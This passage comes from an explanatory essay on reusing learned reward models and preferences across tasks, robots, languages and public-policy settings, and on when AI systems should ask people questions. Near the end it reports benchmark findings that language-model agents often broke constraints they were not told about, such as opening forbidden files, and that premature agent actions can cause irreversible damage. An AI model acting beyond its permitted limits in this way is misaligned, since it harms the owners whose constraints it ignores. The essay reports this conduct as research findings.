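Another of their grids had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent stayed there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes assigned high rewards to squares in that room. When the reward model was a single network, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks,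 every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly changed the original agents' scores, so reporting only those scores, as is usual, would have missed the difference.

### When the walls move or the legs break

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment as well. Their method, AIRL, learns from demonstrations by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. It splits what it learns into a reward that depends only on the current state, g(s), and a shaping term:

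f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms absorb the potential shaping that would otherwise mislead the system under new dynamics. After training, the system discards them and keeps g. g leads to the right policy in every environment if the dynamics meet certain conditions and the true reward also depends only on the state.

In one test, a point had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a goal, and later round the right side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently after the change. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With a new policy trained on AIRL's reward, the ant turned round and crawled with its two remaining legs. It scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward. Copying the old policy scored −58.8, and an older reward-learning method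 did little better.

Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On an unmodified HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. The true reward in this task penalizes large movements, and this penalty depends on the action, so a state-only reward probably cannot represent it.

The ant result has been hard to repeat. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that AIRL could not match the published performance when run on the same disabled ant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the tests to more mazes and to an ant with legs twice as long, but these are still small variations on two tasks.

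### One reward model for many robots

Newer work tries to learn one reward model for many robots and tasks. A vision-language model is given an instruction and a video of a robot's attempt, and scores how far the robot got. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 such models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, each with a human-checked score from 1 to 5. The paper's own model had the lowest average error, 0.67 of a point, on tasks whose descriptions did not appear in its training data.

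The errors varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 points on one laboratory's data and by 1.37 on another's. The best model overall was off by 1.39 on a two-armed robot in Tokyo.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in their model's training data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

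| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The reused reward gave most of the benefit of a person watching every attempt. The smaller RoboReward model did less well in a different laboratory. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that training another robot arm with it raised success from 20 to 55 per cent, while training with the Robometer reward model raised it to 85 per cent. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which taught the robot to repeat the mistake. On a two-stage task, RoboReward produced no improvement, while Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 per cent.

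Robometer was trained on about a million attempts by 21 types of robot, including many failures. Liang and colleagues tested versions of it on 976 new attempts from three institutions, some by robots absent from its training data. They measured how steadily its scores rose during successful attempts and how accurately it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

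| Training | Scores rise during success | Attempts ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus comparisons between attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The values in the middle column vary little between models, although the models differ greatly in how well they tell good attempts from bad. A model can do well on the middle column's measure by giving later frames higher scores. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning about benchmarks that contain only successes.

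Lee and colleagues also found that training on failures helps a learned reward work in new settings. Most robot datasets contain successful demonstrations, so they created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. Without these, the smaller model's error hardly changed on the one robot platform that already supplied real failures, but it rose from 0.85 to 1.45 across the whole benchmark. As in the HalfCheetah test, a reward trained mostly on good behaviour worked where it was learned but failed elsewhere.

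A new environment can be harder for a model than a new robot. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark that tests the two separately, scores whether a model's values rise in the right order. RoboFAC-7B scored 27.1 on new robots and 6.0 in new environments, while ProcVLM-2B scored 53.7 and 45.5 respectively.

### New questions and new languages

Developers of language models now routinely reuse reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes 75,815 prompts from an old collection of human comparisons, ignores the human judgements, and uses a published reward model from another group, Skywork, to score all the new model's answers. It collects no new human judgements, so the result depends on whether Skywork's reward still reflects what people want from answers that did not exist when their preferences were collected.

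Le, Cao and colleagues measured how well reward models carry over from one collection of comparisons to another in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). Three of their collections concern helpfulness. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the original labels of one of these collections picked the preferred response in each. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
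|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The most accurate reward model for a collection of preference data is usually the one trained on it. Across two families of models and six collections, using a reward model trained on a different collection lowered accuracy by 5.22 points on average. The average loss was 8.4 points for the helpfulness collections and only 2.0 for the three harmlessness collections. On one of those three, PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on other collections beat the model trained on it.

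Some of the loss may come from differences between the datasets rather than a failure of learning. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (word fragments) in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The judges also differ: GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, while people labeled Anthropic's data. If two groups of judges have different preferences, a reward model that perfectly learns those of one group will still disagree with the other. Le and colleagues say their design cannot separate these causes.

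The study mainly examined training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Penalizing the strong model for drifting too far from its original internal representations reduced the extra loss caused by weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The 5.22 points lost by changing collections remained, because that loss occurs even with the original labels.

The evidence on whether learned preferences carry over between languages is mixed. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on English comparisons often work in other languages without further training, but are often unreliable in Indian languages with little training text. *mR3* (2025) also describes a persistent gap between English and other languages. Newer models have improved on this, and in *CroCo* (2026) a Skywork reward model beat the earlier results on a benchmark that translates prompts and responses into 23 languages. Translated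 examples can test whether a model recognizes the same good answer in Hindi, but not whether Hindi speakers would have preferred a different one.

### Does accuracy on comparisons predict a good result?

Checking a reward model against held-out comparisons takes much less compute than training a language model on it, so developers would like the check to predict the results of training. How well it does depends on how they use the reward.

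Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts in six areas, most with one good response and three bad ones. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each one on other problems to pick the best of 16 answers written by a language model. The test scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor language models, but those with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models.

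However, results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. For this reason, some of the reward models that scored highest on the test were among the least useful. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe and train their own version rather than reuse the finished model.

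Picking from 16 answers demands less of a reward model than training does, because training can make rare but overrated answers common. In *R-Align* (2026), for example, two reward models had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, and the rewards they gave rose steadily during training. One of the resulting language models kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers an explanation for the weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but their effects on training differ. Misjudging an answer that the model almost never writes has a negligible effect, and underrating a mediocre answer can even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model starts out much more likely to write the mediocre one. Training on the true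 rewards first pushes the model towards the mediocre answer, where it can stay for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer −1, training pushes the model directly towards the best one.

The harm from an error therefore depends on the language model being trained, so a reward model that works for one language model may fail for another. To test this, the researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They also tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores mistakes about answers scoring below the language model's current average. This measure usually predicted the language model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The experiment used a reward model as the "true" reward, so the figures reflect agreement with that model, not with people.

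In robotics, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robot trained with it. They measured accuracy on the same three simulated tasks that the robot then learned, so this was close to a test without reuse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), whose comparisons depend on what an individual user wants, also reports a higher correlation with later performance than other benchmarks. Held-out accuracy seems informative when the comparisons resemble the eventual use, and much less so otherwise.

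### Lakes and health states

Public bodies face the delivery robot's problem whenever they must value something that nobody can buy. An agency deciding whether to clean a lake could ask local households what they would pay, but surveys take time and money, so it often uses a figure from an earlier survey at another lake. Environmental economists call this benefit transfer.

The agency can carry over the average value or the equation behind it. Suppose households at the first lake have an average income of £30,000 and would pay 0.1 per cent of it, or £30 a year. Households at the second lake earn £20,000. Transferring the value gives £30, while transferring the equation gives £20. If a new survey found that they would pay £22, the error would be 36 per cent for the value and 9 per cent for the equation. The equation does better because it includes some of what the value depends on, which is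 also why a reward can do better than a copied policy. It would do no better if the lakes differed in something the equation left out, such as whether people can swim there.

Economists test benefit transfer, which reuses values estimated at one site for another, by surveying the second site too and comparing the results with the transferred values. In *What Can We Learn from Benefit Transfer Errors?*, Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013) collected 1,071 transfer errors from 31 studies. The median error was 39 per cent, and some were far larger. Transferring an equation that predicts values generally worked better than transferring the values themselves, and combining several earlier studies also helped. The new survey has errors too, so these figures do not measure the error from transfer alone.

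Whether an error of 39 per cent matters depends on the cost of the clean-up. If the agency overestimates a benefit of £1 million by that much, it will wrongly approve a clean-up that costs £1.2 million, but it will still make the right choice if the cost is £500,000 or £2 million.

Health services reuse preferences on a larger scale. EQ-5D is a questionnaire that describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Each has three levels, which gives 243 possible states. In a 1993 survey, about 3,000 people in Britain valued 42 of these states by saying how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Dolan (1997), in *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States*, used the answers to fit a model that gives a value for every state.

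The model works much like a reward with known features. Full health has a value of 1. Any departure from it subtracts 0.081, moderate problems with usual activities subtract a further 0.036, and moderate pain subtracts 0.123. A health state with both problems therefore has a value of 0.76. A treatment that restored someone in that state to full health for ten years would gain 2.4 quality-adjusted life years, which the health service can compare with the treatment's price. The people in the survey did not need to know about the treatment, which might not be invented until twenty years later.

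The five features limit what the values can cover. If a treatment improves hearing, the questionnaire captures the benefit only through effects on the listed features, such as usual activities or anxiety. Tastes may also change over time, and revising the values has proved difficult. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) published new values for England, based on a version of the questionnaire with five levels per feature and 3,125 states. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, recommended against using them after a review raised concerns about the data and the model. In its 2022 manual, NICE told companies to convert five-level answers to the older three-level values, so funding decisions under that manual still relied on answers people gave in 1993.

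### Learning what the tasks have in common

A system can also learn in advance what many tasks share, then learn the details once it knows the task. Suppose the owner's tolerance for detours around each kind of ground is the sum of a general dislike of rough ground, with variance 0.8, and a part specific to that ground, with variance 0.2. The total variance is 1, as in the grass-and-gravel example. If earlier questions have revealed the general part exactly, the robot's uncertainty about the owner's tolerance for a new kind of ground starts at a variance of only 0.2. One question lowers this to 1/(5 + 1), or 0.167. A robot without those earlier answers would need five questions to reach the same variance.

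The benefit of reuse depends on the new ground being like the old. If the owner's feelings about the new ground are unrelated to their feelings about the old ground, the robot starts from a misleading guess and gives the new answer a weight of only one sixth. Its expected squared error after one question is then 1.28, compared with 0.5 for the robot that started afresh.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied this idea to robot arms. They trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, such as opening windows and drawers, then adapted it to a new task. The pre-training looks for a starting point from which one small update fits any of the earlier tasks well:

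ψ* = argmin over ψ of Σᵢ L( ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ )

Here ψ stands for the model's parameters, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i, L for the prediction error on them, and α for the size of the update. When a new task arrives, the person answers some comparisons about it, and the system updates the model from that starting point.

On Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this method reduced the number of comparisons needed for a new task by a factor of 20. An earlier method had used 25,000 comparisons to learn to open one drawer, far more than anyone would want to answer. That figure of 20 excludes the comparisons from earlier tasks, which a program generated from known rewards. If people had to supply those too, the method would reduce the total number of comparisons only after it had been used on enough new tasks.

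The designer can also choose the earlier task specifically to learn preferences. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to anticipate the order in which a person would perform the 17 actions needed to assemble a model aeroplane. They had people do a six-action task and learned their preferences from that, instead of asking for demonstrations of the whole assembly.

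They compared two ways to choose the short task. Information gain favours tasks in which people with different weights behave differently, regardless of the later task. Behavioural equivalence measures how likely it is that weights learned in the short task would reproduce the person's own behaviour in the later one.

Suppose there are four equally likely sets of weights, A, B, C and D. In the short task, people with A or B do one thing and people with C or D do another, so watching someone provides one bit. If the aeroplane task also divides A and B from C and D, that bit is all the robot needs, and the equivalence score is 1. If the aeroplane task divides A and C from B and D, the same bit is useless, and the score is 1/2, no better than a guess. A short task that separated all four would provide two bits, which is enough in either case, but it would probably take longer.

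In studies with 22 people online and 19 in person, short tasks that scored well on either measure led to better predictions in the longer task. For some longer tasks, behavioural equivalence yielded shorter source tasks that predicted about as well. This works only because the designer already knows the later task, so it saves the person's time the same way narrow questioning does.

Adapting a broad reward model also works at a larger scale. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on 11,000 attempts from a dataset of robot failures and corrections, which nearly doubled its score for ranking attempts, from 0.44 to about 0.8. The vision-language model underneath it, trained on the same attempts but without Robometer's earlier training, reached only 0.1. Most of the ability to rank attempts therefore came from the broad training.

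Adaptation can overwrite what the system learned before. *FLoRA* (2025) shows this for a simulated robot closing a drawer, where ordinary further training on new preferences distorted rewards the model had previously got right. *FLoRA* instead leaves the original network unchanged and learns a small correction to it, so the old reward is still available if the next task resembles the earlier ones.

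## Is it better to wait and ask when the decision arrives?

A robot that saves its ten queries until it reaches the town can ask all of them about the ground it finds there. Its expected loss is 0.091 on either grass or gravel, however wrong the designer's guess was. The best plan for asking in advance had a loss of 0.133 when the designer correctly put the chance of grass at 90 per cent.

Late queries may be more burdensome, perhaps because they interrupt the owner at work. If the robot can ask only k of them, the loss is 1/(1 + k), which is below the 0.133 from asking in advance as long as k is at least seven. Waiting is therefore still better if a late query is 1.4 times as burdensome as an early one. A poor guess strengthens the case for waiting. When the guess was reversed, asking in advance had a loss of 0.311, and three late queries would reduce that to 0.25. With ten equally likely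 kinds of ground, ten early queries leave a loss of 0.5, the same as a single late query.

This arithmetic covers one task. If the robot makes many deliveries, an answer from one trip also helps on later ones, so a robot that asks only when a decision arrives still learns its owner's preferences over time. The burden on the owner depends on how often the robot has to interrupt them before it has learned enough.

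### Correcting the system only when it errs

Amin and colleagues put a limit on that number. In their model, each task adds a known reward R to the person's lasting reward θ, and the system proposes a policy. If the policy's value under θ + R is more than ε below the best possible, the system has made an error, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

Each policy has a list x of how much it uses each feature. Its value is (θ + R)·x, which multiplies each of those amounts by the feature's weight and adds the results. The system keeps a set of rewards that might be the true one, and this set is an ellipsoid (an ellipse in two dimensions, an egg-like shape in three).

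1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every reward whose weights all lie between −1 and 1.
2. When a task arrives, choose the policy that would be best if the ellipsoid's centre, c, were the true reward.
3. If the person accepts the policy, leave the ellipsoid alone.
4. If the person demonstrates a better policy, x*, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre and discard the half that conflicts with the demonstration.
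5. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, and wait for the next task.

The cut in step 4 follows from two inequalities. Under the true reward, the person's policy is better than the system's by more than ε. Under the centre, it is no better, because the system chose the best policy for the centre. Subtracting one from the other gives

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The task's own reward R cancels out, so the system can combine corrections from tasks with quite different goals. Each correction shows which side of the centre the true reward is on.

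Suppose the delivery robot must learn two weights, for grass and gravel, and ε is 0.1. Its first estimate of both is 0. On the first trip, a short cut over a lawn saves time worth 0.2, so the robot takes it. The owner's true weight for grass is −0.6, which makes the short cut worth −0.4, and the owner shows the robot the way round the lawn. The robot discards every reward with a positive weight for grass, and the weight at the centre of its new ellipse is −0.47. The correction implies a weight below −0.3, but the algorithm uses only the cut through the old centre, which is enough for the proof.

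### How many errors are possible?

Each cut removes half of the ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid must include some of the removed half. In the example, its area is 23 per cent smaller than the previous ellipsoid's. In general, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown weights. This guarantees a reduction of at least 15 per cent for two weights and 4 per cent for ten.

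The shrinking cannot go on for ever. Any reward that the system discards differs from the true one by more than ε/2 in at least one weight, so a small region around the true reward always survives. Comparing the volume at the start with the volume of that region gives the largest possible number of errors:

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

This limit is of the order of d² log(d/ε), and it holds for any sequence of tasks, even one chosen to confuse the system. With two weights and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 48 errors. Making ε ten times smaller raises it only to 76, but using ten weights instead of two raises it to 1,064. If the reward has a separate number for every state, d is the number of states minus one, since adding a constant to every state's reward changes nothing.

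In the worst case, any system makes at least order d log(1/ε) errors. In the proof, an opponent picks tasks that each depend on one weight, and sets each task's known reward so that, given the system's remaining uncertainty, two options are equally likely to be the better one. Any system then errs about half the time. A round of d such tasks produces about d/2 errors and halves the uncertainty about each weight, so reducing the uncertainty to ε takes about log(1/ε) rounds.

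If the system can choose the tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to find every state's reward to within ε, however many states there are. It designs an environment where, from each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. It then adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes where the person stays. Each demonstration halves the possible range of every state's reward at once, so four are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.1, and seven to within 0.01.

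However, each of these demonstrations has to show what the person would do from every state, which for 100 states amounts to a hundred yes-or-no answers. The total number of answers is of order d log(1/ε), the same order as the minimum number of errors when an opponent picks the tasks.

The model also requires the person to judge a whole policy, which is demanding. Amin and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the person watches a single trip, stops the system when it takes a clearly inferior action, and demonstrates from that point on, because a demonstration from the start of the trip might never reach the place where the system went wrong. Since single trips involve luck, the system averages a batch of corrections before each cut. This raises the limit on errors by a factor of roughly 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times stricter allows about a hundred times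 as many errors.

### No more errors, but no full knowledge either

After its one correction, the delivery robot still has the wrong weight for grass, −0.47 instead of −0.6. It crosses a lawn when the time saved is worth more than 0.47, and the owner would object only if it were worth less than 0.50. The owner will therefore correct the robot about grass again only if a short cut saves time worth between 0.47 and 0.50. If no town has gravel, the robot's weight for gravel stays at 0, which causes no errors.

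Behaviour in one environment leaves much of the reward undetermined. The method avoids this problem because it is designed only to stop errors on the tasks that arrive, and it learns only as much of the reward as those tasks require. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the system err, each of its weights must be within ε of the true one. But the system cannot determine whether it has reached that point or has only seen similar tasks, so a robot that has gone a year without a correction may still err on its first day in a gravel town.

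### Acting and asking in one process

Waiting for an error before learning is crude, since a system could also ask just before it would err. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares two designs. In reward learning, one part of the system estimates what the person wants, and another part acts on that estimate without asking anything more. In assistance, a single process does both, and asking a question is one of the actions it can plan.

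On the podcast TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. If it has to settle the reward before it starts, it must either guess or do nothing until she comes home. An assistive robot makes the crust, which is the same for all three pies, and asks about the filling when Alice gets home.

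A system that waits can also skip questions that will probably never matter. A household robot that tries to learn the whole reward in advance might ask what time Alice likes dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and eventually where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars. All of these concern her reward function, but an assistive robot can predict that the last one is unlikely to affect anything it does, and put off asking until there are signs of aliens. It can also learn by watching Alice. If she starts collecting ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

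Shah describes reward learning as equivalent to a form of assistance in which all the communication comes first. An ideal assistive system could always follow the same schedule, so being free to ask later cannot make it worse off. But this argument assumes optimal behaviour, and the paper doesn't explain how to train a system to achieve it, which is hard when there are many possible rewards. Earlier experiments mostly used about ten possible rewards or fewer, in small grids. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for an assistant that works repeatedly with the same person and sees only what that person does.

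### When is a question worth an interruption?

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a system that decides at every step whether to ask. Before deployment, it learns how good each action would be under many possible rewards. While it works, it considers asking the person to choose between two actions, and estimates how much the answer would improve what it does next:

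EVOI(q) = E over y of [ max over a of E( Q(a, r) | y, D ) ] − max over a of E( Q(a, r) | D )

EVOI is the expected value of information, Q(a, r) is the long-run value of action a under reward r, D is the answers so far, and y is the answer to query q. The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum separately for each possible reward, which would make every query worth zero, so the formula here follows the paper's verbal definition instead. The system asks the best available query if its EVOI is above a fixed threshold, and otherwise carries on without asking.

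For example, the robot has to choose between a paved route and a partly grassy one. It considers the owner equally likely to dislike grass or not mind it. Without asking, it would take the grassy route, which has the higher average reward. The owner's answer would make it switch about 40 per cent of the time and would increase the reward by 0.48 units, averaged over all answers. The robot should ask if the interruption would reduce the owner's reward by less than that. If the paved route were so long that even an owner who disliked grass would avoid it, asking would have no value because the answer could not change the robot's choice.

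Twenty-two people tried the method in a driving simulator, where the car asked them questions such as whether to slow down or overtake. Of the other two methods, one asked when the car was uncertain about the value of its best action, and the other asked at random moments. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| When the car asked | "Asked at important points" | "Drove the way I wanted" | Gap from preferred speed | Queries |
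|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer was valuable | 5.32 | 5.36 | 7.9% | 8.2 |
| When it was uncertain | 4.00 | 4.73 | 14.7% | 10.3 |
| At random | 4.23 | 4.32 | 11.3% | 8.8 |

On average, 8.5 of the uncertainty-based method's 10.3 queries were the same as the one before. A car's estimate of how good its best action is can be uncertain even when there is no doubt about which action is best.

No one in the study answered questions before the drive, so it compares only ways of asking late and gives no direct evidence that asking late is better than asking early. The system also needs training tasks that resemble those it will face, so some of the guessing about the future happens when choosing training tasks instead of when choosing questions. It also assumes that people answer instantly. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give people time to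 think.

### Asking about what someone has just experienced

Answers given when the decision arrives may be better as well as more relevant. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, note that people find it hard to judge a home from a description but can judge it quickly once inside. They cite a survey in which 80 per cent of prospective buyers said they knew whether a home was right for them as soon as they stepped in.

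Their model applies this to a thermostat that trades comfort against electricity prices. The thermostat asks questions such as how much money a person would need to save to accept one degree more for an hour. Answers are noisier and take more effort when the conditions in the question are unlike any the person has recently felt, as when someone is asked in January about a hot August afternoon.

If asking when the decision arrives halves the error variance of the delivery robot's answers, each late query gives as much information as two early ones. Four late queries then leave a loss of 1/9, or about 0.111. This is lower than the loss from the best early plan, which uses more than twice as many questions.

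In simulations of 1,000 hours, Perrault and Boutilier compared a thermostat that asked a question only when the answer was worth the penalty for asking with one that asked every hour until it had used up 200 questions. The selective thermostat asked 180 questions on average, only 44 of them in the first 100 hours. Its total reward, after subtracting the penalties, was 4 per cent higher. The lead grew to 17 per cent when later rewards were discounted by 1 per cent an hour. This steep discount heavily favours putting off questions, because a penalty 100 hours away counts for only 37 per cent of its full value.

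The benefit of continuing to ask was clearer when the seasons changed. A longer simulation ran through 500 hours of winter, 500 of summer and another 500 of winter. Thermostats that had used up their questions in the first winter did badly in the summer. The selective thermostat began asking more when summer came, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned the person's winter preferences.

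These tests simulated users with a model in which answers get worse the further a question is from the user's experience. The results show what a system gains if real people answer this way, but not whether they do.

### How late is too late?

When a decision takes a long time to carry out, an answer that comes halfway through may arrive after much of the work is done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this for language-model agents. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks, then supplied it at a set point during the work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows results for short tasks that involve software tools. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

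| Missing information | Given at 10% of the work | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

An agent that learned early what to produce did almost as well as one that had known from the start. If it learned this 30 per cent of the way through the task, most of that benefit was gone. Information about data lost its value more slowly, though at the very end it did more harm than good. In code repair, agents still benefited from learning a missing rule 90 per cent of the way through, with a success rate of 0.68 compared with 0.56 without it. Some of these averages are based on very few tasks, so small differences mean little.

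Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of the work depends on the missing answer. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on it, then

value of the answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

While the robot makes the pie crust, C stays at 0, so the robot can wait to ask about the filling. C rises once it starts chopping apples. The best time to ask is after the task is known but before the first step that depends on the answer.

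Agents left to choose when to ask missed that moment. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the session and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 per cent of the way through. Newer models have replaced all three, but Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, still found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They train a model by rewarding it for asking when a request is ambiguous and for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely.

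The person also has to be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that users asked about software faults can usually answer questions about behaviour they have observed, but not about the program's internal state. This fits the idea that people answer best about what they have experienced.

### The case against waiting

The owner may be out of reach when the robot arrives, and a robot that has waited to ask must then act on what it knew at the start, with a loss of 1. If the chance of reaching the owner is p, waiting has an expected loss of 0.091p + (1 − p), which is below 0.133 only if p is above 95 per cent. At 90 per cent, saving all ten questions for later has an expected loss of 0.182, while the best plan, asking five questions about grass now and saving five, reduces it to 0.114. The early questions prepare the robot for the likely task in case the owner can't be reached,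 and the later ones can be used to ask about gravel if it turns up.

The same arithmetic applies to a robot that can reach its owner but doesn't realize that it needs to. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in 20,160 runs of newer language-model agents on 48 tasks. When the goal was unclear or missing, agents often failed to finish, and some stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear or missing, such as which files the agent must not open, the share of tasks completed fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that respected the constraint fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have let them finish much of the incomplete work but would not have prevented most of the violations.

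A missing goal hinders an agent and prompts it to ask, but a missing constraint doesn't. Many lasting preferences are constraints. For example, a robot can cross a lawn and deliver a parcel on time, and the owner may not see the damage until evening. Asking in advance doesn't solve this if the robot doesn't know what to ask, but a designer can at least review a list of early questions and add to it.

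Some first errors are also irreversible. The error limits in repeated inverse reinforcement learning don't account for severity, so a scratched wheel counts the same as a drowned robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that an agent's premature actions can do permanent damage. It has the agent ask beforehand when a question should reduce its uncertainty about the goal, which only helps if the agent is uncertain. Gulati and colleagues cite a proof by Benjamin Plaut and others that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. If the owner has to keep answering at that rate, waiting saves little effort.

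Waiting helps less when many tasks arrive together. Suppose ten deliveries start at the same moment, nine over grass and one over gravel, and the owner has time for ten questions in total. The best division is again eight questions about grass and two about gravel, with an average loss of 0.133 per delivery. The robot would have the same loss if it had asked in advance and guessed the proportions of grass and gravel correctly, so waiting only removes the need to guess.
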